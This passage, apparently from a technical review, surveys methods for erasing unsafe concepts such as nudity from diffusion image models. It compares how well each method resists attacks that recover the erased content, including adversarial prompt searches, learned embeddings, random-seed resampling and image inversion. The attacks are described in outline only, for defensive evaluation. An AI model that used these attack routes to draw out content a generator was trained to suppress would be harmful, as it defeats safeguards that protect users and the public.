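The two timings also suggest that the search for attacks takes most of the time. The 29 additional steps add 66.44 seconds, or about 2.3 seconds each. If every step takes equally long, the full search takes roughly 69 of the 78.57 seconds, and the update with its retain prompts takes only about ten. A method that found equally strong attacks in fewer steps could therefore save most of the time.

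### Styles, objects and other models

Zhang and colleagues also erased one artist's style and four kinds of object, with a retain weight of 0.5.

| Erased concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, AdvUnlearn | FID, ESD | FID, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 18.71 | 16.96 |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 20.95 | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 21.4 | 17.78 |
| Tench (a fish) | 48% | 4% | 18.12 | 17.26 |
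| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 24.81 | 17.92 |

Here AdvUnlearn was better than ESD on both measures for every concept. The trade-off between robustness and quality is evidently much smaller when the concept is narrow. Some of the improvement in FID probably comes from the retain set, which plain ESD lacks, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Each object's test set had only 50 prompts, so the 4% for tench means two successful attacks.

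The edited models leave out the erased object and draw the rest of the prompt, which is what the training rewards. Asked for a garbage truck in a parking lot, the model drew the parking lot without the truck. Asked for a baby tench in a pond, it drew a human baby in a pond, because "baby" no longer referred to a fish once "tench" was dropped.

Nudity was the only category of harmful image in these experiments, and AdvUnlearn did worse on it than on any other concept. The experiments didn't include violence or hateful imagery. The good results for churches and fish are weak evidence that the method would work on those categories, because a violent scene has no single object or fixed set of visual features to remove.

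Because AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, Zhang and colleagues could put the encoder trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 into other models without further training. Models less similar to the original gained less protection and lost more image quality. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative, the attack success rate fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. It fell from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen, a more distant variant, and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper. FID, which is higher when image quality is worse, rose by 2.41 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 3.84 in Protogen and 4.39 in DreamShaper.

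This pattern makes sense because the encoder learned to produce embeddings that were safe for one denoiser, and a denoiser with different parameters can respond to them differently. Reusing an encoder saves nearly a day of training, but a developer would have to test every new combination before relying on it.

Because the training changes only the text encoder, the denoiser keeps everything it had learned about drawing nudity, and the protection depends on the encoder never passing it a suitable embedding. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) describes a test that bypasses the text input. After robust erasure of golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial text no longer produced them, but their visual features were still in the model.

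## What have later training methods improved?

AdvUnlearn needs most of a day to remove one concept, its search can miss strong attacks, and it protects ordinary images with a list of prompts fixed in advance. Later methods mostly address one of these defects at a time.

Figures for these methods are comparable only within one team's experiments. For nudity erasure with a method called RACE, the developers report an FID of 25.16, while a later comparison by Yin and colleagues gives 16.05. The developers generated 5,000 images and Yin and colleagues used a set of 30,000 captions, and FID tends to be higher with fewer images.

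### Cheaper searches

Most of AdvUnlearn's computation goes into finding attacks. *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) reduced this computation by attacking the model at a single noise level.

Kim and colleagues started from the observation that a diffusion model can also classify pictures. To decide whether a picture shows a church or a parachute, one adds noise to it, runs the denoiser once with each word as the prompt, and picks the word that gives the smaller prediction error. This can work even at one noise level. An attack holds the picture fixed and searches for an embedding that makes the error small, so one noise level might be enough for that too. They tested this on an ESD model that had unlearned nudity, and attacks using only one noise level brought nudity back.

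RACE adds a small change $\delta$ to the embedding of the concept's name, with every entry of $\delta$ limited to a fixed range. After the search has found a damaging $\delta$, training minimises

$$L_{RACE}=\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c+\delta,t)-[\epsilon_0-\eta(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_0)]\|_2^2$$

The bracket is ESD's target, where $\epsilon_c$ is the original model's prediction for the plain name. AdvUnlearn instead gives the original model the attacked input, which can weaken the correction. In the running example, RACE's target stays at −0.4 regardless of the attack. Kim and colleagues compared RACE's loss with a version of ESD's loss that uses the altered embedding throughout. On ordinary I2P prompts, that version produced nudity 8% of the time and had an FID of 33.12, while RACE produced nudity 5% of the time and had an FID of 25.16.

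Two of the attacks tested, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, use the protected model's own gradients to search for a prompt that works. RACE lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity from 80% with plain ESD to 47%, for churches from 68% to 38%, and for Van Gogh's style from 36% to 4%. It lowered P4D's success rate for nudity from 75% to 49%.

Erasing Van Gogh's style did little damage to ordinary images, raising FID from 19.16 to 20.65, but erasing nudity did more, raising it from 18.88 to 25.16. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because a style can be erased in the cross-attention layers alone, while nudity needs changes elsewhere in the denoiser. They tried two remedies, but neither seems worthwhile. Penalizing changes to the original parameters improved FID only to 24.42 and brought UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate back up to 62%. Erasing close synonyms along with the main word lowered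 the success rate by one percentage point but raised FID to 30.97.

RACE's search is also weaker than AdvUnlearn's because it reuses one noisy image for every step. When Yin and colleagues compared search methods, nudity attacks found this way had a CLIP score of 22.64, compared with 23.35 for attacks found with AdvUnlearn's kind of search.

Their own method, S-GRACE, keeps the single image but adds a hint about meaning:

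$$L_{atk}=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\|_2^2+\lambda\,[1-\cos(\tau(c_e),\tau(c'))]$$

The first term is the usual attack loss. The second compares the text encoder's output for the altered input $c'$ with its output for the concept's name $c_e$, and grows as the two outputs become less similar. It takes very little compute because it involves only the text encoder. The hint raised the CLIP score for nudity only slightly, from 22.64 to 23.42, but had a much larger effect on the finished model. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 73.94% of the time against a model trained without the hint and 12.68% against one trained with it. When Yin and colleagues made $\lambda$ five times larger, the success rate rose to 37.32%.

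S-GRACE saves further time in the correction step, which trains the text encoder without running the denoiser at all. For each adversarial input it minimises

$$[1+\cos(\tau(c_e),\tau_\theta(c'))]+1.2\,[1-\cos(\tau(c'),\tau_\theta(c'))]$$

where $\tau_\theta$ is the encoder in training. The first bracket pushes the new embedding away from the concept, and the second keeps it close to what the adversarial input used to mean. A third term, left out here, holds the embeddings of 16 harmless prompts in place.

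The result is easier to see with vectors. Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions of the original embeddings of the concept and of the adversarial input, both with length 1. If training could choose the new direction $u$ freely, it would minimise $a\cdot u-1.2\,b\cdot u$, and the best choice is

$$u\propto 1.2\,b-a$$

This is the input's old meaning with the concept subtracted. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The new embedding then has a similarity of about −0.06 with the concept and about 0.55 with the input's old embedding, so some of the surrounding content remains. The same formula may help explain why too strong a hint does harm. If the search returned an input whose embedding exactly matched the concept's, $b$ and $u$ would both equal $a$, and training would change nothing. Yin and colleagues instead say that an excessive hint lowers the quality of the attacks.

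S-GRACE runs for four rounds, each of which generates eight adversarial embeddings and then updates the encoder 50 times. A full run therefore uses 32 attacks, compared with 1,000 for RACE. Yin and colleagues measured run times of 4 minutes for S-GRACE, 72 minutes for RACE and 1,170 minutes for AdvUnlearn.

S-GRACE is sensitive to which language model writes its harmless prompts. When Llama 3, a smaller model, wrote them instead of GPT-4, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate nearly doubled to 23.94%. AdvUnlearn had a similar weakness in its retain set.

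### Attacks that the search did not cover

Someone who has the model's weights can use embeddings far from the concept's name. One attack learns an entirely new embedding that makes the protected model draw the concept again. During training, RACE searches only a small neighbourhood of the name, so it gives no direct protection against embeddings outside that neighbourhood.

In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier robust methods failed because they did not search the embedding space thoroughly. STEREO separates the search from the final erasure. The first stage uses several rounds of adversarial training only to collect inputs that still produce the concept. The second stage erases the concept once, using an objective that combines those inputs with a harmless anchor concept to limit damage to other images. The search took 33 of the 40 minutes that Yin and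 colleagues measured for STEREO.

They compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity erased. The attack columns give success rates.

| Method | Training time (minutes) | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 40 | 75.00% | 80.00% | not reported | 14.36 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1,170 | 19.72% | 21.13% | 57.75% | 15.04 |
| RACE | 72 | 49.00% | 47.00% | 71.13% | 16.05 |
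| STEREO | 40 | 29.58% | 30.99% | 5.63% | 15.70 |
| S-GRACE | 4 | 14.79% | 12.68% | 59.86% | 15.01 |

(The original model's FID is 14.05. Yin and colleagues reran some of the methods and copied other figures from earlier papers where they judged the settings to be the same.)

S-GRACE took a tenth of STEREO's training time and resisted P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk better. But the learned-embedding attack succeeded against S-GRACE in well over half of cases. Only STEREO resisted that attack, which succeeded 5.63% of the time. STEREO's search uses the same attack, so the low rate shows that STEREO resists what it was trained on. Against the other two attacks, it did worse than AdvUnlearn. These results suggest that a low success rate for one strong attack does not imply a low rate for another.

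The ranking on quality also depends on the measure. S-GRACE has a slightly better FID than STEREO, but its CLIP score is 29.44, compared with 30.23 for STEREO and 31.34 for the original model, so it probably follows harmless prompts less closely than STEREO does.

*SuMa* (2025) likewise finds that AdvUnlearn and RACE remain vulnerable to the learned-embedding attack and that STEREO withstands it, though it reduces image quality somewhat. SuMa treats a concept as a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the embedding space, and maps it onto the subspace of a similar but distinct concept. After training, for example, a request for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck. *SuMa* reports attack success rates comparable to STEREO's, with a better balance between erasure and image quality. The experiments cover objects, subclasses of objects, celebrities and artistic styles. These are all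 narrow concepts with obvious substitutes, and it is less clear what could substitute for a violent scene.

### Many descriptions instead of one word

Diversified Unlearning, from Pham and colleagues, widens the coverage without any search. In place of the concept's name alone, training uses the name in many ordinary contexts. To erase Barack Obama, for example, it pairs "Barack Obama" waving with "a man" waving, and does the same for shaking hands and other situations:

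$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(\tau(c+c_e))-\epsilon_\theta(\tau(c+c_a))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $c$ is the context, $c_e$ is the erased concept and $c_a$ is the substitute. Because both sides share the same context, training has to remove only the person, not the waving. Pham and colleagues also argue that a name in context overlaps less with neighbouring concepts than the bare name does, so training on it damages those concepts less.

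This doesn't carry over directly to methods that edit the cross-attention matrices, because their loss acts on the embedding of the whole prompt. Suppressing that embedding suppresses "waving" and "smiling" along with the person. For these methods, Pham and colleagues blend only the embeddings of the concept's own words with embeddings drawn from the contexts.

Developers could add Diversified Unlearning to most existing methods. In celebrity erasure, it improved the erasure score given by a GPT model by roughly 50% over training on keywords. Pham and colleagues also report better resistance to three attacks that try to recover erased concepts, including Ring-A-Bell, which prepares its prompts without access to the protected model. They compared it with the same methods trained on keywords, so the results don't show how contexts chosen in advance compare with an adversarial search. Contexts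 written by a person or a program cover the ways people normally describe something, but optimised attacks often look unlike anything a person would write.

### Violence and illegal activity

Most of the progress has been on nudity, styles and objects. RACE lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate only from 79% to 68% for violence and from 85% to 80% for illegal activity. S-GRACE lowered it to 37.62% for violence, but only to 73.47% for illegal activity.

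Yin and colleagues looked for the cause in the attacks that S-GRACE finds during training. They generated an image from each of the 32 adversarial embeddings and used CLIP to score how well it matched a description of the concept. The average score was 27.66 for nudity, 22.62 for violence and 20.83 for illegal activity. Churches averaged only 20.22, but that was because the first two rounds had erased the concept almost completely, which left little for later rounds to find. For violence and illegal activity, the embeddings matched the concept poorly in every round. The encoder was therefore learning to suppress things that only loosely resembled violence.

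A faster search would not fix this. S-GRACE's hint compares each input with a word's embedding, but a word such as "violence" covers fights, wounds, weapons and much else, so the search has no typical picture to target.

### Protecting the neighbours

Erasing one concept from a model damages some of the remaining concepts much more than others. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) measured this by generating 200 images per concept before and after erasure and comparing how well they matched the concept's name. Removing nudity lowered the match for "women", "men" and "person" but hardly changed it for "bamboo". Removing garbage trucks lowered the match for "boat", "car" and "bus".

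Many methods try to preserve the rest of the model by penalizing changes to its prediction for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string. Bui and colleagues found that erasing a concept changes the predictions for such prompts very little, so protecting them achieves little. If erasure shifts the prediction for "a photo" by 0.05 and the prediction for "woman" by 0.4, the squared penalties are 0.0025 and 0.16. A loss that includes only the first penalty is almost zero and does nothing to correct the larger shift for "woman".

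Their remedy is to search, before every update, for the concept that the erasure is currently harming most. If $d(a,b)$ is the squared difference between the edited model's noise prediction for prompt $a$ and the original model's prediction for prompt $b$, training solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\left[\,d(c_e,c_n)+\lambda\max_{c_a}d(c_a,c_a)\right]$$

The first term moves the erased concept $c_e$ towards a neutral prompt $c_n$. The second restores the most damaged concept, $c_a$. This has the form of adversarial training, but the inner search finds concepts that the defence damages rather than ways to bypass it, so the method does not by itself make a model harder to attack.

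Checking every word in the vocabulary before each update would take too long. Bui and colleagues first tried adjusting an embedding freely, starting from the erased concept, but the search soon led to plain backgrounds in the object's colour. They then restricted the search to real vocabulary entries. Their method gives every entry a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient, using Gumbel-Softmax to concentrate nearly all the weight on one entry. This kept the search on meaningful, related concepts.

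When they erased garbage trucks, protecting "road" preserved the other concepts better than protecting a neutral prompt, and choosing the most sensitive concept again at each step worked best. They report better erasure and preservation than with the early methods ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation. None of these early methods includes adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show how the idea would work in a model that also has to resist attacks.

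AdvUnlearn became much more robust after Zhang and colleagues filtered out retain prompts that were likely to produce nudity. Removing nudity most affects the concepts closest to it, and the filter would probably remove some prompts about them. Protecting those concepts could therefore preserve part of what the erasure is supposed to remove.

AEGIS, from Li and colleagues, avoids this risk by using no retain prompts. It limits how far the parameters move from their original values, and settles conflicts with the erasure by changing the direction of the update. If $g_e$ is the erasure update and $g_r$ the retention update, and the two point in partly opposite directions, AEGIS removes the conflicting part of the second:

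$$g_r'=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_e}{\|g_e\|^2}\,g_e\qquad\text{if } g_r\cdot g_e<0$$

With $g_e$ = (1, 0) and $g_r$ = (−0.5, 0.8), the corrected retention update is (0, 0.8). It no longer undoes the erasure but still protects the model along the second axis. When the two updates agree, AEGIS does not change either one.

Erasure therefore always has priority. In the earlier example with a single parameter, whose best value was −1 for erasure and 0 for ordinary images, the two updates point in opposite directions. The projection would remove the entire retention update, and the parameter would go to −1. The method can only help when the model has other directions in which to preserve ordinary images, as a network with hundreds of millions of parameters presumably does.

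AEGIS also changes the erasure target, deriving it from an input optimised to approximate the centre of a class of related descriptions rather than from one hand-picked word. This addresses Li and colleagues' finding that erasing "nudity" with ESD barely affected more loosely related words. They report markedly lower attack success rates than earlier methods, with FID and CLIP scores as good or better.

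### Changing fewer parameters

Another way to limit the damage is to alter only the parameters that matter most for the unwanted concept. SalUn selects these parameters once, before training. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, found that this selection goes out of date because the set of influential parameters changes after every update.

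TRuST reselects which parameters to update at each step. It generates an image of the concept, computes the CLIP score between that image and the concept's name, and calculates how strongly each parameter in the cross-attention matrices affects the score. It updates only the parameters the paper calls "concept neurons", whose influence is more than two standard deviations above the average. A separate loss term on 1,000 ordinary photographs preserves the model's other abilities.

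TRuST has two alternative erasure losses. One, the concept influence penalty, reduces the number of selected parameters. The other, concept sensitivity reduction, makes the predicted noise less sensitive to them:

$$L_{CSR}=\beta\log\left|\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{\partial\theta}\right|+L_{preserve}$$

The loss uses a logarithm because the raw gradients are around $10^{-11}$, too small to train on. Mansi and colleagues recommend this loss for combinations of concepts, such as a child drinking beer, where the model should still draw children and beer separately. The influence penalty counts parameters. A count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training must use a smooth approximation, which the published formula doesn't specify.

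In its own test, this method's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are the strongest of any method here. The first five rows show the share of prompts that yielded nudity.

| Test | Original model | AdvUnlearn | TRuST (influence penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary I2P prompts | 17.9% | 26.0% | 0.11% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.5% | 16.0% | 0.83% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 96.8% | 27.3% | 6.2% |
| P4D | 98.9% | 20.0% | 0.27% |
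| UnlearnDiffAtk | 79.7% | 21.1% | 1.18% |
| Change in FID | 0 | +2.06 | +0.016 |
| CLIP score | 31.3 | 28.6 | 30.95 |

If these figures are correct, TRuST nearly avoids the trade-off between robustness and quality, but one entry is a reason to wait for an independent test. On ordinary I2P prompts, AdvUnlearn appears to produce more nudity than the unprotected model, 26% against 17.9%. This is implausible for a model that resists deliberate attacks much better than the original, and Yin and colleagues measured only 7.75% for AdvUnlearn on 142 I2P prompts selected for nudity. The baseline model or the measurement behind that row may be faulty. TRuST also leaves the text encoder unchanged, on the assumption that the encoder is already robust to small changes in the prompt.

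### Training on safe and unsafe pairs

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains only the text encoder. It used a language model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to write 50 explicit prompts and five harmless versions of each that keep the setting but drop the nudity. A small second network, called a discriminator, learns to classify prompts as explicit or harmless from the encoder's output. In alternating steps, the encoder is trained so that the discriminator can't tell them apart, while another loss term keeps the harmless prompts close to their original embeddings. This differs from AdvUnlearn's adversarial training because the opponent is a classifier rather than a computed attack on the image generator.

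A short mathematical argument connects the discriminator to the images. Let $R_c$ be the probability that an explicit prompt yields nudity after training, and $R_a$ the same probability for a harmless prompt. Then

$$R_c\le R_a+\max_{h}\left|\,P_c(h=1)-P_a(h=1)\right|$$

where $h$ ranges over classifiers that sort embeddings into two groups, and $P_c$ and $P_a$ are the shares of explicit and harmless prompts that land in one of the groups. The denoiser stays fixed, so every embedding has a fixed probability of leading to nudity. One possible classifier picks out all embeddings above a given probability. If even the best classifier cannot separate the two kinds of prompt, both kinds fall above that line equally often, and they yield nudity equally often.

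If the best classifier flags 60% of the explicit prompts and 55% of the harmless ones, and harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, then explicit prompts can produce it at most 6% of the time. With the original encoder, a classifier can separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, so the bound is close to 100% and therefore useless.

The bound is limited in practice because fooling one small discriminator doesn't prove that no classifier could succeed. It also applies only to the average over a given range of explicit prompts, while an attacker looks for the worst case.

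Farashah and colleagues found that the discriminator has to examine every word of the prompt. CLIP's encoder passes information from each word to the words after it, so later words can still carry information about nudity even if training neutralises the explicit word. When they trained on the explicit words alone, attack prompts from MMA-Diffusion succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the full method.

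TEA trains in about five seconds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the average success rate of three sets of ready-made attack prompts from 92.58% to 1.14%. AdvUnlearn's result was practically the same, at 1.38%, but TEA had the better CLIP score, 30.72 against 29.17. These success rates depend heavily on how the attack is run. P4D prompts succeeded against AdvUnlearn 1.1% of the time in this comparison, but 19.72% of the time in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, who ran the P4D attack against each protected model instead of reusing prepared prompts. Farashah and colleagues also tested attacks with full access to the model, and these succeeded least often against TEA among the methods they compared.

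TEA can also remove several concepts at once. After it erased ten celebrities, a face classifier recognised them less than 1% of the time. For celebrities the model was supposed to keep, the recognition rate was 82.6%, compared with 89.8% for the original model.

A language model wrote TEA's training prompts once, before training began. It could instead write a new batch after every round, targeting the harmful images the current model still generates. The prompts would then be an attack that adapts as the model changes, though it would be limited to readable language.

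Preference optimisation uses pairs of images instead of prompts. The technique comes from language models, where each training example pairs a better and a worse answer to the same question. In safety training, the better image is harmless and the worse one is its unsafe counterpart. DUO, which Shin and colleagues combined with steering, and SafetyDPO both use this technique.

A diffusion model doesn't state how probable an image is, so its error in predicting noise serves as a substitute, with a smaller error meaning a more probable image. Let $s$ be the amount by which training has reduced this error on the safe image, compared with a frozen copy of the original model, and $u$ the reduction on the unsafe image. The loss is

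$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta(s-u)),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. At the start $s$ and $u$ are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the error on the safe image falls by 0.1 and the error on the unsafe one rises by 0.2, then $s-u$ is 0.3, and with $\beta$ = 5 the loss drops to 0.20.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. It would also be 0.20 if the error had risen by 0.1 on the safe image and 0.4 on the unsafe one, so a model can lower the loss while getting worse at drawing the safe image. Preference training therefore needs another term to preserve quality, as ESD does.

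Working from images has a clear advantage for content that is hard to name, because a developer can show the model an unsafe picture without describing it. The correction also doesn't depend on one phrase. How well this works depends on the pairs of safe and unsafe images. If the unsafe images are also darker than the safe ones, or mostly show women, the model can learn to avoid generating dark images or women.

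### Newer image generators

The evidence on robustness comes overwhelmingly from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, models from 2022. Mansi and colleagues tested TRuST on version 1.5, partly because many earlier studies had used it. Bui and colleagues used version 1.4, and Yin and colleagues used it to compare RACE, STEREO and AdvUnlearn.

Yin and colleagues also tried S-GRACE on SDXL, a larger model with two text encoders, but trained only one of the encoders. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, S-GRACE reduced the share of images with nudity from 11.33% to 5.42%, while ESD reduced it to 10.27%. They tested only these ordinary prompts, not attacks, so the result provides little evidence about robustness.

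TEA has the best evidence on a newer architecture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and adds a text encoder called T5 in which every word can influence every other word, not only later ones. On its large version, the same three sets of attack prompts gave these success rates:

| Method | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | CLIP score |
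|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.30% | 37.97% | 47.11% | 32.25 |
| SAFREE | 23.10% | 26.58% | 25.62% | 31.88 |
| DES | 17.70% | 32.91% | 23.97% | 32.12 |
| TEA | 5.40% | 6.33% | 10.74% | 31.13 |

DES also trains the text encoder. TEA protects the model much better than the other two methods, but the model follows harmless prompts somewhat less well. With TEA, attacks on the new model succeed 7.49% of the time on average, compared with 1.14% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though the new model was less vulnerable without protection. Farashah and colleagues also moved the trained encoders into a different model, FLUX.1-dev, without further training, and attack success rates fell on all three sets of prompts.

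TEA can move between models in this way because it needs only a text encoder that is separate from the image generator. A system that uses one network to both read the request and produce the image has no separate text encoder, so a developer would first have to decide which internal representation to train.

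## Where does trained resistance fail?

A developer who trains a model against attacks chooses what the search for attacks can change. AdvUnlearn varies one extra embedding in front of the concept's name, RACE shifts the name's own embedding slightly, and TEA works from a list of written prompts. But the image also depends on the random noise it starts from, any photograph the user supplies, and any later training of the model. Most documented failures involve something the search did not vary.

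### Embeddings that match no word

Zhang and colleagues tested their finished AdvUnlearn models with four attacks. PEZ, PH2P and UnlearnDiffAtk search for a prompt made of ordinary tokens. CCE uses pictures of the erased concept to learn a new embedding, which replaces a word's embedding in the prompt.

| Attack | Searches for | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
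|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | words | 3.52% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PH2P | words | 5.63% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | words | 21.13% | 2% | 6% | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| CCE | an embedding | 39.44% | 28% | 36% | 48% | 24% | 44% |

For nudity, the learned embedding succeeded almost twice as often as the best word-based attack. The gap was wider for styles and objects, which adversarial training had seemed to block almost completely. The learned embedding recovered Van Gogh's style in 28% of attempts, compared with 2% for the best word-based attack.

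Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the space the attack can search. A written prompt can only combine entries from a fixed vocabulary, but a learned embedding can take any value, including values far from every word. No search can cover such a space thoroughly, because its volume grows too quickly with radius. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, and an embedding in Stable Diffusion has hundreds of dimensions. AdvUnlearn also searches this space, but it takes only 30 small steps from each random start, so it corrects the model in only a few small regions.

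An attacker needs two things for this search: the model's weights, to compute the gradients, and software that accepts an embedding in place of text. Someone running a published model at home has both, while a customer who can only type prompts into a website has neither. A service that let customers upload embeddings for personalised pictures would remove part of that barrier.

The known remedy is to include learned embeddings in the training attack, as STEREO does. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of object and three art styles in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). When they attacked with a learned embedding, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 6.3% of STEREO's images, compared with 58.2% for RECE, a closed-form method. Against UnlearnDiffAtk, RECE had looked almost as safe, at 7.2% compared with STEREO's 3.7%. But STEREO's wider coverage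 also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.8% of its images, compared with 71.7% for RECE. Yin and colleagues had found only modest damage from STEREO when they measured FID on everyday captions, so FID may miss the loss of particular objects.

### Prompts prepared in advance, and prompts fitted to the model

Mansi and colleagues distinguish static adversaries, which use a fixed list of prompts, from adaptive ones, which search for new prompts using the defended model itself. The adaptive search therefore reflects whatever the training changed.

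Adversarial training does well against fixed lists of prompts. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how often an object detector still found the erased class. They took their adversarial prompts ready-made from Ring-A-Bell.

| Method | Adversarial training | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts |
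|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | no | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | no | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | no | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | yes | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The prepared prompts more than doubled ESD's failures but had no effect on Receler's. This is good evidence that training on attacks helps against an attack the developer did not use, but it doesn't measure how well Receler resists someone who can run a new search on it. P4D, for instance, did far better against AdvUnlearn when researchers ran it on that model than when they reused prepared prompts.

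Training lowers the success rate of the inputs it covers, but an adaptive attack can search for the ones it missed, which a fixed list can't do. If 1% of all candidate prompts still work, a list drawn at random from them will succeed about 1% of the time, but a search needs to find only one. The adaptive success rate is therefore the relevant one for a developer who publishes weights. For a service that only returns images, the real rate is probably between the two, because users can't compute gradients but can keep trying.

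Some harmful requests contain no erased concept. Mansi and colleagues point out that image generators can combine things they learned separately, so innocuous concepts, such as a child and beer, can make an objectionable picture. A search around the name of one forbidden concept will not find these cases. An earlier method, CoGFD, uses a language model to identify harmful combinations and then erases them, but Mansi and colleagues note that it protects only against the combinations the model identified.

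### The same prompt from another start

Each picture begins with fresh random noise, which affects its content as well as its details. The same prompt can therefore produce a safe image one time and an unsafe one the next, even when nobody is attacking the model.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, measured how much results depend on the random seed, using 200 prompts for nudity. They ran each prompt from one fixed seed and then from 20 different ones, for 4,000 images per method. Among the prompts that produced no nudity from the fixed seed, and so would have passed a one-seed test, 55% of images from the 20 seeds contained nudity for Forget-Me-Not, an early erasure method, and 7% did for ESD.

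Even 7% adds up for a user who presses the button repeatedly. If every passed prompt had the same 7% chance of failing each time, the chance of at least one nude in 20 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.07)^{20}\approx 0.77$$

The real share of such prompts is lower because some fail more often than others. Judging from ESD's totals, prompts that failed from the fixed start failed again about half the time. The wording clearly matters a lot, but it doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

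Receler, whose adversarial training searches over prompts, had a rate of 12%, so resistance to altered wording does not guarantee resistance to unlucky starting noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to erasure methods picking their starting noise at random during training. Once the concept has become rare, most starts produce harmless pictures, from which the model learns little. Training also uses few updates, because more would damage other images, so it rarely includes the starts that still produce the concept.

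Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, looks for those starts. Before an update, the current model generates pictures from 20 random starts, and a nudity classifier gives each picture a score $A_i$ between 0 and 1. Training then uses only the four highest-scoring starts and multiplies the erasure loss for each by

$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{\bar A+\gamma}$$

where $\bar A$ is the average score of all the candidates and $\gamma$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that there are five candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.2, so the first start gets a weight of 4.5 and the second 0.5. This is close in spirit to adversarial training, except that the search picks the worst of several random starts and does not optimise one.

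| Method | Nude images out of 4,000, before | After | Rate for prompts that passed once, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 | 201 | 7% | 2% |
| ACE | 491 | 60 | 4% | 0.5% |
| EAP | 1,142 | 638 | 25% | 10% |
| Receler | 693 | 326 | 12% | 6% |

(EAP is the method of Bui and colleagues that protects the most damaged concept, and ACE erases a concept from the unprompted predictions as well as the prompted ones.)

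Komaei Koma and colleagues counted the nude images with a different classifier from the one that guided training, so the models are less likely to have merely learned to evade the detector used in training. Human raters largely agreed with the counts. Image quality, as measured by FID, improved for ESD and Receler but worsened for ACE and EAP. EAP's FID rose from 16.70 to 17.75.

The remedy helps less against deliberate attacks than against ordinary prompts. It cut the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts against ESD from 45.68% to 35.55%, a reduction of about a fifth, compared with three-fifths for ordinary prompts. A developer would still have to train against difficult wording as well as difficult starts. Komaei Koma and colleagues also acknowledge that no finite sample can rule out rare failures. A prompt that gives 20 safe pictures in a row could still produce an unsafe one more than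 10% of the time.

Users can also change the number of denoising steps, but at least one safeguard has stayed effective when this number varies. *SafeRedir* (2026) describes a method that redirects the embeddings of unsafe prompts. Its developers trained it only on pictures made in 50 steps, and its forgetting rate stayed above 97% when they varied the number from 25 to 250.

### Pictures as inputs

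Erasing a concept by changing how the model responds to words may not work when a user edits an existing picture. One common editing technique, inversion, runs the denoising process backwards to find starting noise from which the model can rebuild the picture. The user then generates from that noise with a new prompt. Because the noise carries much of the picture's content, the prompt may not need to name the erased concept.

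Weng and colleagues inverted pictures of the erased objects, then generated images from the result with an empty prompt. When they used the erased model for both steps, the object reappeared in more than 90% of images from the methods without adversarial training. It reappeared less often with Receler, which suggests that Receler's adversarial training helps somewhat with pictures too, even though it uses only text.

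Every picture in this test already showed the erased object, so part of the high rate comes from copying. Someone who already has a forbidden picture gains little by making the model reproduce it. Edits that start from an ordinary photograph of a clothed person are more worrying, and these results are only indirect evidence about them.

Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a repair applied during image generation. It uses the original model's cross-attention to locate regions associated with the erased concept, then replaces them with fresh noise before denoising continues. This reduced the reappearance rate by up to 40% in the hardest test. IRECE needs no retraining, but it does require a copy of the unerased model and a program that the user can't switch off, so it suits a hosted service much better than a published model.

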